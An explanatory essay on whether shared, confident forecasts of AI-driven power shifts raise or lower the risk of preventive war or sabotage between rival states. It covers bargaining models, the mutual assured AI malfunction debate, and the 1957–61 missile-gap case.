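# Whether better forecasts of AI-driven power shifts make preventive war more or less likely

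## Why an expected loss of power can cause war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Political scientists have used the idea to explain conflicts such as the First World War and the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A country that built AGI well before its rivals might gain an economic and military lead that they could not close. A government that expected to fall behind in this way would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres, laboratories or chip factories while an attack could still make a difference.

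Two nuclear-armed states, neither strong enough to dictate to the other, might receive the same forecast from analysts they both trust. If both believed that one of them would dominate the other through AI within a few years, they might settle their disputes before the balance shifted, or the state that expected to lose might strike first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised the practical version of this problem in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark 2025). He asked whether it is better to inform policymakers deeply about powerful AI or mostly to leave the subject alone, and he did not think the case for informing them, the obvious answer, was conclusive.

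He was responding to Burdette and Demelash, who judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. But that probability depends on what leaders expect as well as on what AI turns out to do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about the pace of progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace. Forecasts influence those beliefs, so the quality of forecasts might affect the chance of war.

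### Preventive and preemptive war

A preemptive attacker thinks an enemy attack is imminent and wants the advantage of going first. A preventive attacker may expect no attack this year or next, but it fears that the balance of power is shifting against it. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines prevention as a strategy of using force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states, and sums up its logic as "better now than later". The declining state is the one that expects to lose relative power, though it may well be the stronger of the two today. Its rival is the rising state.

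Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other not to do so. Neither man is growing stronger or weaker, so the danger comes entirely from the advantage of shooting first.

How often the preventive motive has caused wars depends on whether it must be sufficient by itself or only contribute. Fearon thinks it more prevalent than the preemptive motive, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy, who has spent much of his career on the subject, can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Both views can be right, because the motive can be common and still need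 something else to cause a war, such as a live dispute or a favourable military moment. Levy therefore prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy rather than a type of war, though he concedes that the phrase "preventive war" is too entrenched to drop. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* applies the phrase to Iraq in 2003.

The term "war" is also loose when applied to AI. Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, as well as missile strikes, as possible preventive attacks. An attacker might hope to keep some of these deniable, or at least small.

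### Why war needs explaining at all

Fearon's article is influential largely because it shows that a state's expectation of gaining more than it loses does little to explain why it fights. Suppose two players must divide $100, and either can choose to fight for the whole sum instead. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20). Any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. Such bargains exist because fighting costs both players money, and they exist even when the odds are lopsided, since a player with a 90 percent chance of winning will hold out for a bigger share. An explanation of war therefore has to show why two states that can both see such a bargain sometimes fail to reach it.

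One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. If both players in the example feel certain of winning, a fight looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Talking does not easily resolve this. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces in the region. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the quality of the Japanese army, and Japan would have reduced its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

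The other answer is the commitment problem. Here the two states agree about everything: who is stronger, who will be stronger, what each wants. They still cannot make a deal, because one of them will have a reason to break it later and no authority stands above them to enforce it. (Fearon allowed a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but thought it weak. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then showed that it is really a commitment problem too. Two states could always raffle an indivisible prize at the odds that a war would give them, and save the cost of the war, if each could trust the other to honour the draw.)

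Most of the argument about AI forecasts depends on which of these answers fits. If rivals would fight because they disagree about who is ahead, a forecast they both trust ought to help by removing part of that disagreement, but agreement does not help if they would fight because nobody can enforce a promise between them. Fearon remarks that preventive war occurs in his model despite the two states' agreement about relative power, and partly because of it. In Powell's similar reading of the approach of the Second World War in Europe, learning more about the adversary brought the war closer. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's ambitions, and went to war as it became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

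In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, rather than because it fears being attacked later, as is usually assumed. A later war would be costly for the rising state too, and the rising state will seldom need one. It can ask for more, and the declining state will give way because refusing would mean fighting at bad odds. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over the price of oil. In the AI case, a government could likewise be quite sure that its nuclear weapons will keep invaders out and still dread the terms it would have to accept on trade, borders and its allies' security in ten years' time.

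### A model with numbers

The simplified version of Fearon's model below shows when this fear is enough to cause war. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real states.

Two states divide 1 unit of value today and expect to divide a future worth $F = 4$ units in today's terms. Fearon's model has an endless series of periods, and if each counts for 80 percent as much as the one before, all the later ones together are worth 4. The declining state would win a war today with probability $p_1 = 0.6$, and the war would cost it $c = 0.5$. The winner takes everything, present and future, so war is tempting because it locks in today's odds before they get worse. If the states stay at peace, the power shift happens, and the declining state then receives a share $p_2$ of the future, equal to its new chance of winning a war.

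War now is therefore worth

$$(1+F)p_1 - c = 5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 2.5$$

to the declining state. Peace is worth at most $1 + 4p_2$, which is what it gets if the rising state hands over the whole of today's unit as the price of being left alone. The declining state strikes if even this falls short of 2.5, and so whenever $p_2$ is below 0.375.

| Share after the shift ($p_2$) | Worth of that future | Concession needed today | Can the rising state pay it? |
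|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no shift) | 2.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Yes, just |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes, with everything there is |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | No |

If the declining state's power falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the rising state can compensate it by conceding 0.9 of the one unit at stake today. If its power falls to 0.1, the rising state would have to concede 2.1, which is more than the whole unit.

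The rising state would be willing to make up the difference later. Suppose it offered all of today's unit and half of the future, 3 units in total. The declining state would prefer that to the 2.5 units it expects from war. If the rising state would also lose 0.5 units by fighting, it would prefer the deal too, since it would keep 2 units instead of an expected 1.5. But the declining state can't rely on the offer, because after the shift the rising state can take nine tenths of the future and has no reason to stop at half. Fearon notes that the declining state has a matching problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining position and not need a war now. But a threat to fight with a one in ten chance of winning is hard to believe.

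In general the strike threshold, the share below which the declining state prefers war now to any peace on offer, is

$$p_2^* = \frac{(1+F)p_1 - c - 1}{F}.$$

The costs of war matter a lot, especially between nuclear powers. If $c$ rises from 0.5 to 2, the threshold drops to zero, and even a complete loss of power would not make war worthwhile. If $F$ rises from 4 to 10, so that the states care more about the future, the threshold rises to 0.51, and a much smaller loss is enough to make war worthwhile.

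The threshold of 0.375 also depends on how the two states would bargain after the shift. They would still save something by not fighting, and the model assumes they would split that saving evenly. Fearon lets the rising state keep all of it, which with the same numbers raises the threshold to 0.475, so even a fall to 0.4 would lead to war. Powell considers the most that a rising state could credibly offer. If it gave the whole saving to the declining state, the threshold would be 0.275. A forecast of 0.1 leads to war in all three cases, but whether a forecast near 0.4 does depends on details of later bargaining that no government could know in advance. The model also assumes that $p_2$ is known and that neither state controls the shift, though the rising state may be choosing it.

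### What a forecast can be about

The prediction that one side will dominate through AI combines several claims, and a forecaster can be right about some and wrong about others.

The most obvious factor is the size of the expected shift, the distance between $p_1$ and $p_2$. Levy expects the temptation to attack to grow with the size of the shift, but he adds that a limited shift can also provoke an attack if the rival crosses an important military threshold, most clearly by acquiring nuclear weapons.

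The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell's condition for breakdown is that power shifts by more in a single period than the two states save by not fighting, hence his phrase "large, rapid shifts". If the declining state's chances of winning fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in five equal steps, one per period, the rising state can concede enough to prevent war at every step, even if it drives as hard a bargain as Fearon's does. The largest concession it has to make is 0.9 of that period's unit. The same total loss caused a war when it came all at once. Levy gives less formal reasons for worrying about speed. A fast rise leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or negotiate, and its leaders may take the pace as a sign of how powerful the rival will eventually become.

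The date of a power shift also matters, because the declining state can use it to judge how long an attack could still stop or delay the rival's rise (its strike window). Some of the shifts that Levy lists came with something like a timetable. The trans-Siberian railway would let Russia project more power into East Asia, and German leaders expected Russia's army reforms and railway modernisation to be complete by 1917. A forecast that "AGI will eventually decide who leads" may be right about the size of the shift, but it gives military planners very little to work with because it has no date.

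Durability is the least discussed of the four, and in the model it matters about as much as size. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. In the model, a large but temporary loss of power need not lead to war. If the declining state's share falls to 0.1 but recovers to 0.6 once a quarter of the future's value has passed, the rising state can keep the peace by conceding a share of 0.6 today. If the lead lasts for half of the future's value, it would have to concede 1.1, slightly more than the whole. Levy reports that British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and he considers this the critical factor in their choice of appeasement. The effects of an attack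 may also be temporary. If a rival can rebuild within a few years, a strike may not be worth the risk. The model assumes that a victory settles everything permanently, which is the assumption most favourable to striking.

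## The case that confident forecasts make a strike more likely

A declining state that is unsure about its future has some reason to wait, because its fears about the rival may be exaggerated and a war would do it great harm either way. If both states came to trust a forecast of a large power shift, that reason would disappear, but the commitment problem would remain. On this view, better forecasting is dangerous because it removes doubt that was helping to prevent war.

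The numbers from the previous section show how this could happen. Suppose that a war costs the declining state 0.5, and that its share of the future will either stay at 0.6 or fall to 0.1. Neither state knows which, and both put the chance of the fall at 40 percent. The declining state then expects a share of 0.4, and the rising state can keep the peace by conceding 0.9 of today's one unit. Now suppose that both receive a perfect forecast before they bargain. Six times out of ten, the forecast shows no shift, and a small concession keeps the peace. The other four times, it shows the fall to 0.1. The rising state would have to concede 2.1 units to make up for that, but only one is available, so they fight a war they would have avoided without the forecast.

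With these numbers, the declining state attacks once it puts the chance of the fall above 45 percent. A state that started at 50 percent would attack without a forecast, and a perfect forecast would prevent that war half the time. So the argument applies to rivals who are worried, but not enough to attack without a forecast.

That description may fit nuclear powers well, because the more a war costs, the more confident a state has to be before it starts one. The required confidence is 45 percent at a cost of 0.5, 70 percent at 1, and 90 percent at 1.4. Above 1.6, even certainty is not enough. A vague fear that AI will make a rival dominant should therefore almost never lead one nuclear power to attack another, but a forecast might if its leaders really believed it.

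### Which beliefs would tempt leaders to attack

Burdette and Demelash try to identify which expectations about AGI would be dangerous. Their framework has four variables: the character of the expected power shift, how well the various ways of preventing it would work, what a state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival would make once it was stronger, as well as war, which fits Fearon's point that a declining state mostly fears the peace it would have to accept.

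Forecasts of AI progress bear mainly on the first variable. Burdette and Demelash think leaders would be most tempted to attack if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military edge, especially if they also expected the changes to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. Forecasters try to estimate each of these things, and an accurate forecast that confirmed them all would put leaders in the most dangerous position the framework allows.

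A confident forecast would not be enough by itself to cause a strike, though. Clark quotes a passage in which the two researchers describe leaders who might "roll the iron dice". These leaders believe both that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they can prevent this by force without setting off a general war that could destroy them anyway. The second belief depends more on the rival's missiles and data centres than on the pace of AI research, so a government could accept the most alarming forecast and still think that attacking a nuclear power was the worse choice.

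Burdette and Demelash estimated a low probability of war from three scenarios for preventive military action. This is compatible with their finding about beliefs, because an attack could be several times more likely when leaders hold all the alarming beliefs than when they hold none, and still be unlikely.

They also compared two motives. A state might attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first or, if it already has AGI, to keep its monopoly. They think the second motive is relatively more likely. The working paper refers to preventive war, while *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version that Clark cites, refers to preventive attacks, which can include smaller operations.

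One possible reason for this ranking, inferred from the four variables, is that a state with AGI depends less on a forecast because it can see what AGI does for its own economy and armed forces. If AGI has already strengthened its military, the state can also expect its attack to work better and the retaliation to do less damage. A state without AGI would have to rely on a prediction when deciding to attack a rival that might soon be much stronger.

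A state with a monopoly on AGI is also a declining state, since its rival is catching up. A shared and confident forecast that AGI is decisive could therefore give the state that is behind a reason to strike before its rival gets AGI, and the state that is ahead a reason to strike afterwards.

### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang share many of these worries but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

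Rivals would have two reasons to interfere. The racing state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the second outcome to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. They describe responses that escalate from espionage and covert interference with training runs to cyberattacks on the power and cooling of data centres, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

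They deny advocating attacks. If the threat works, nobody makes the bid and nobody has to carry out the threat. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that limited sabotage does not look like the start of a general war. They also want data centres located away from cities, and enough transparency and inspection for each side to see what the other is doing.

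The state threatening sabotage has to believe, while sabotage can still make a difference, that its rival is heading for dominance. The racing state has to believe that the threatening state believes this, or it will treat the threat as a bluff. A confident shared forecast would therefore make sabotage more likely if the racing state carried on, but it would also give that state a stronger reason to stop. The forecast could lower the overall chance of an attack if the second effect were large enough.

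In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts rough probabilities on the steps of the argument. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

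| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will act in ways that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

His three probabilities multiply to about a 25 percent chance that threats and sabotage of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance of damaging sabotage, whether or not the United States then backs down. Only the first claim depends on foresight. If China were certain to hold the belief it describes, the chance of damaging sabotage would rise from 42 to 60 percent with nothing else changed.

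Confident forecasts probably would change how far China escalates, because Delaney expects that to depend on the strength of its convictions. His list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks through deniable sabotage, frequent assassinations of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations, and he thinks they become much less likely towards the end of the list. Much of his 42 percent presumably consists of cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, so it doesn't contradict the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash give. The figures are one researcher's estimates, more useful for showing which steps matter than for predicting what China will do.

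### Whether the shift would be large enough

The argument that confident forecasts lead to war assumes that the power shift will be large, that a strike could stop it, and that the rising state cannot offer a guarantee its rival would trust. Critics of MAIM have questioned all three assumptions.

Delaney doubts the shift would be large mainly because nuclear deterrence may survive superintelligence. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network an attacker could reach. Even a speculative attack, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, would be unlikely to disable everything, and dozens of surviving warheads could be enough to deter. An accurate forecast of AI progress might therefore still overestimate the resulting shift in power.

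In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a sudden shift in power. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects many of the advantages to take years to become tangible, because scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories still have to make things. No single moment would then give one state absolute dominance or be the obvious time to strike.

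Mazarr thinks this will be clear enough to leaders to calm them. But he accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold could change everything. He also does not deny that leaders who believed a forecast of sudden dominance might do something dangerous. He and the people he criticises therefore disagree mostly about what an accurate forecast would contain.

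If states have already threatened to attack, the lack of an obvious moment creates a different danger. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had raised this earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They predicted that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The risk they describe comes from poor information, so better forecasts should reduce it by causing fewer false alarms, though leaders would have more reason to act on a true one.

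Delaney adds that a leading state could exploit the lack of a clear line. It could increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so gradually that its rival never saw a reason to intervene on any particular day. Against this, he notes that ambiguity can also deter. Nobody knows precisely what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever did. A state can also show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage, which leave time to negotiate. (Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied to their critics, and Delaney drew on their reply as well as on the criticisms.)

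The declining state may also not see the shift coming. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage, but he thinks it may fail to foresee the consequences, because predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on it. He also thinks influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that the current approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. If progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is very slow, the American lead may never become decisive. He thinks a transition that takes months to years would probably give China time to respond.

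However, a RAND paper reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* allows that uncertainty about AGI may either add to the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. The argument that confident forecasts make a strike more likely depends on the second effect being stronger.

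### Whether a strike would work

The model in the previous section assumed that a victory would settle everything permanently. An attack on data centres would more likely delay the shift in power. Suppose the two states keep dividing things according to their power after the attack, each period still counts for 80 percent as much as the one before, and the attack costs the declining state 0.5 units and is sure to succeed. Delaying that state's fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is then worth 0.4 units if the delay lasts one period, 0.72 if it lasts two, and 0.98 if it lasts three. Preventing the fall permanently is worth 2.

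The rising state can try to buy its rival off. If the declining state normally gets 0.6 of today's unit, the rising state can offer it the remaining 0.4. An attack must then gain the declining state more than 0.9 (the cost of 0.5 plus the 0.4 on offer), which takes a delay of three periods, or eleven if the attack has only an even chance of success. So a state could be certain that its rival was about to become dominant and still have no attack worth making.

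Critics of MAIM doubt this. Mazarr repeats the argument he made with Rehman and colleagues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat of attack would also not deter a state that thought it could reach superintelligence first, because it could then prevent the attack.

Delaney is less pessimistic about sabotage because computing power for AI is very centralised at present and defending it would take time and money. An attacker could also insert malicious code into a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the leading state unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently, but that deterrence would be especially worth considering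 given substantive evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else and keep that position. Good evidence of a coming shift would thus make threats more attractive even to people who don't want to race.

Burdette and Demelash want to make attacks more costly for the attacker. If progress towards AGI requires ever larger computing facilities, they suggest building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that it does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience. In the model, resilience either raises the cost of an attack or lowers its chance of success, and either way a state has to be more confident before it attacks.

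But resilience can also remove the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to keep the peace should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and have less need of missiles. He suggests that people who prefer an American lead should instead harden data centres before they need to.

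The better advice may depend on how strongly leaders believe the forecasts. A half-convinced government will probably give up if cheap sabotage stops working, while one that is sure it faces subjugation may move on to more expensive sabotage.

### Whether the rising state could offer a guarantee

Even an effective strike would be unnecessary if the declining state could trust its rival to leave it alone. Delaney doubts that China would trust the United States, which has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do in advance that would bind it after the shift in power, because the usual international pressures would no longer work on it.

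He mentions one unusual possibility. The United States could require, in the specifications for its AI models' behaviour, that they not help it overthrow foreign governments and that they block any attempt to build an AI without this safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

A dominant state might also hold back out of self-interest. Delaney points out that a decisive strategic advantage guarantees victory, but the winner could still lose a great deal. Subduing China might divert resources from a booming economy and sacrifice gains from trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons might put American cities at risk. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to reason this way, they would have less to fear from a forecast of American dominance. But they would be relying on their judgement of American interests, which could change.

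Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, so the state that expects to decline would promise restraint too. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem alone. His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, therefore combines them with better intelligence about rival AI programmes, continued investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would build a threat to attack first into the relationship. A country that stays close to its rival in AI needs the rival's promises less, because it has a smaller power shift to fear.

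### Clark's dilemma

If the danger depends on what leaders believe, the people who brief them share some responsibility for it. Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash that the future of conflict over AI probably comes down to whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning persuaded that AGI will transform the world. Persuaded leaders would be more likely to act. Staying quiet, the other side of his dilemma, means hoping that powerful AI somehow brings stability when it arrives. He does not say which he would choose. (Elsewhere in the same newsletter he praises a book about the dangers of superintelligence for stating its case clearly, under a heading which includes the advice that people should say what they think.)

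The risk depends partly on what the briefing contains. Clark notes that the danger falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because leaders may feel they have time to catch up, and rises if AI systems can improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly. An honest forecaster might have to report either prospect. But the briefing should also cover Burdette and Demelash's other variables. A leader who hears only that AGI will be decisive has learned the most dangerous part of the analysis. If the leader also hears that an attack might delay a rival only briefly and could start a nuclear war, the briefing may do much less harm. Such briefings have less research to draw on than they might. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, points out that the effect of AGI on the US-China rivalry has received less rigorous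 attention than the technology itself.

Saying nothing would also work only if everyone did it. If Delaney is right that China will follow American AI closely through espionage, American analysts who stayed silent would mostly be keeping their own government in the dark. Delaney also sees some value in alarm. He says supporters of MAIM should raise China's awareness of the risks of racing, because a rival that doesn't see the threat will not deter anyone. He thinks making the American government more attentive to AI risks is desirable whatever one thinks of MAIM, because the government would then monitor and regulate AI research at home more closely.

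## The case that clearer forecasts make a strike less likely

Sarah Kreps thinks a government in doubt is more likely to assume the worst than to wait, whereas the case for saying little about AI to leaders assumes it will wait. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *Racing Toward Clarity*, implies that forecasts both rivals could check would remove a common reason for striking. She also concludes that the world might be safer if AGI came sooner.

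### Kreps's argument

Kreps worries less about AGI itself than about the years before it arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming, but they can't tell how far along their rivals are, what the rivals intend, or what would provoke them. She thinks most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other, and a longer pre-AGI period gives them more chances to do so.

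Progress in AI is unusually easy to misread because it depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders rarely see, whereas analysts can count missiles. Companies also do much of the leading work, and their timetables may differ from their governments' plans, so outsiders could mistake a careless corporate decision for national policy.

She proposes getting through this period quickly and in view of the other side. She assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can follow published test results, the computing power used in training runs and companies' disclosures about their models, but the models' designs and training data stay secret. Each side could then update its expectations as its rival advanced. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties may come earlier.

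Once AGI exists, Kreps expects it to help more directly. She thinks it could help with prediction and planning, for example by estimating the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a blockade would escalate. She thinks governments and companies would build their own simulators and voluntarily adopt common tests and output formats, rather than share a single system under the United Nations, which she considers implausible. If these simulators gave broadly similar forecasts of where a military move would lead, diplomats on both sides could start from the same odds.

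This last proposal comes too late for the period that worries her most, because the simulators need AGI or something close to it. Her case for the pre-AGI years therefore depends mainly on visible progress, which could help sooner.

### Why states that cannot see assume the worst

Kreps takes her theory from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, and a second state, unable to tell whether those steps are defensive, prepares for an attack. The first state sees those preparations and feels less safe. This can happen even if neither wants a war. For example, a government might build a computing cluster to defend its networks, but its rival would see only that the cluster could also produce cyberweapons. Kreps adds that a state caught in this spiral may fear that its adversary will be stronger later and find it rational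 to strike sooner, which is the preventive motive.

Whether a better forecast causes or prevents war depends on what a government would believe without it. In the earlier numerical example, the declining state put the chance of a fall in its power at 40 percent and did not attack. Suppose that 40 percent is the true chance, but the state knows nothing about its rival's programme and assumes 90 percent. It will then attack every time. A perfect forecast would limit the attacks to the four cases in ten where the fall is really coming. The same forecast caused four wars in ten cases in the earlier example, but here it prevents six.

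Both sides may also overrate their chances of winning, which political scientists call mutual optimism. Fearon's two players who each felt certain of winning the $100 were an extreme case. With 5 units to divide, no power shift coming and a war that costs each side 0.5, two states that each see a 65 percent chance of winning both value war at 2.75, and no division gives both that much. In general, no bargain is acceptable to both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent. If both believed the same forecast, the total would fall to 100 percent.

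Nuclear weapons make this kind of war harder to start. If each side would lose 2 units by fighting, the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 180 percent, so both would have to be almost sure of victory. Mutual optimism is more plausible as a cause of sabotage. One government might be confident that its cyberattack would stay secret while the other was confident that its data centres were safe.

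Better information can therefore correct a state's exaggerated fear of its rival or exaggerated confidence in itself. It is less useful for judging intentions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so a state could measure its rival's capacity accurately and still not know what that capacity is for. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on watermarks or distinct hardware that would make military systems recognisable.

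### The missile gap

The United States once made the kind of forecasting error Kreps has in mind, and then corrected it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. In December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

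The agencies made their joint forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates. The table below uses three declassified estimates: the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), and the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961). The actual numbers come from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection edited by Bird and Bird that includes an internal CIA history.

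| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | about 300 | about 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | a few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | no figure | 75–125 |
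| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The main February 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBMs was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. The agencies knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about deployment. The CIA later admitted that they would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. The agencies based their estimates partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by claiming in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The Soviet leadership had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

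The agencies made this error even though they shared their evidence and the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. American spy planes had found no launch sites, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule them out. Some analysts still found the lack of evidence odd. Roland Inlow, one of them, estimated that a large deployment would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

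The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. By the summer of 1961, satellites had covered enough territory for analysts to see that most of the suspected launch sites were not launch sites or had barely been started. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The September estimate was still somewhat high for 1961, but the photographs had also improved the forecast, and its range for mid-1963 included the true number.

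While the error lasted, it mainly led the United States to build weapons. Bird and Bird report that Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. They credit the correction with making defence procurement more rational in 1962 and 1963, and with exposing Khrushchev's bluff just as a crisis over Berlin was coming to a head.

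Washington then let Moscow know that the bluff had failed. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Soviet boasts about missiles. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech did not cause him to back down. But because of it, each government knew that the other knew the true balance, which is close to what Kreps hopes visible progress in AI would achieve.

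The same information also made an attack look easier. The American Prospect (1994) reports that the United States had 185 ICBMs and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs in 1961, so the missile gap favoured the United States. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes how, that September, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed planning for a limited nuclear first strike on the handful of Soviet ICBMs, in case the Berlin crisis turned violent. He wanted an alternative to the existing war plan, which involved thousands of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy asked the military whether such a strike was feasible, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tacitly rejected the idea.

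General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles, doubted the new estimate. He told Kennedy that the Soviets might launch a surprise attack and that, if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. The Air Force had also kept its own estimates high, and Bird and Bird note that it stood to gain from an exaggerated threat. So better information did not convince everyone, and Kaysen's proposal depended on the Soviet missile force being as small as the new evidence suggested.

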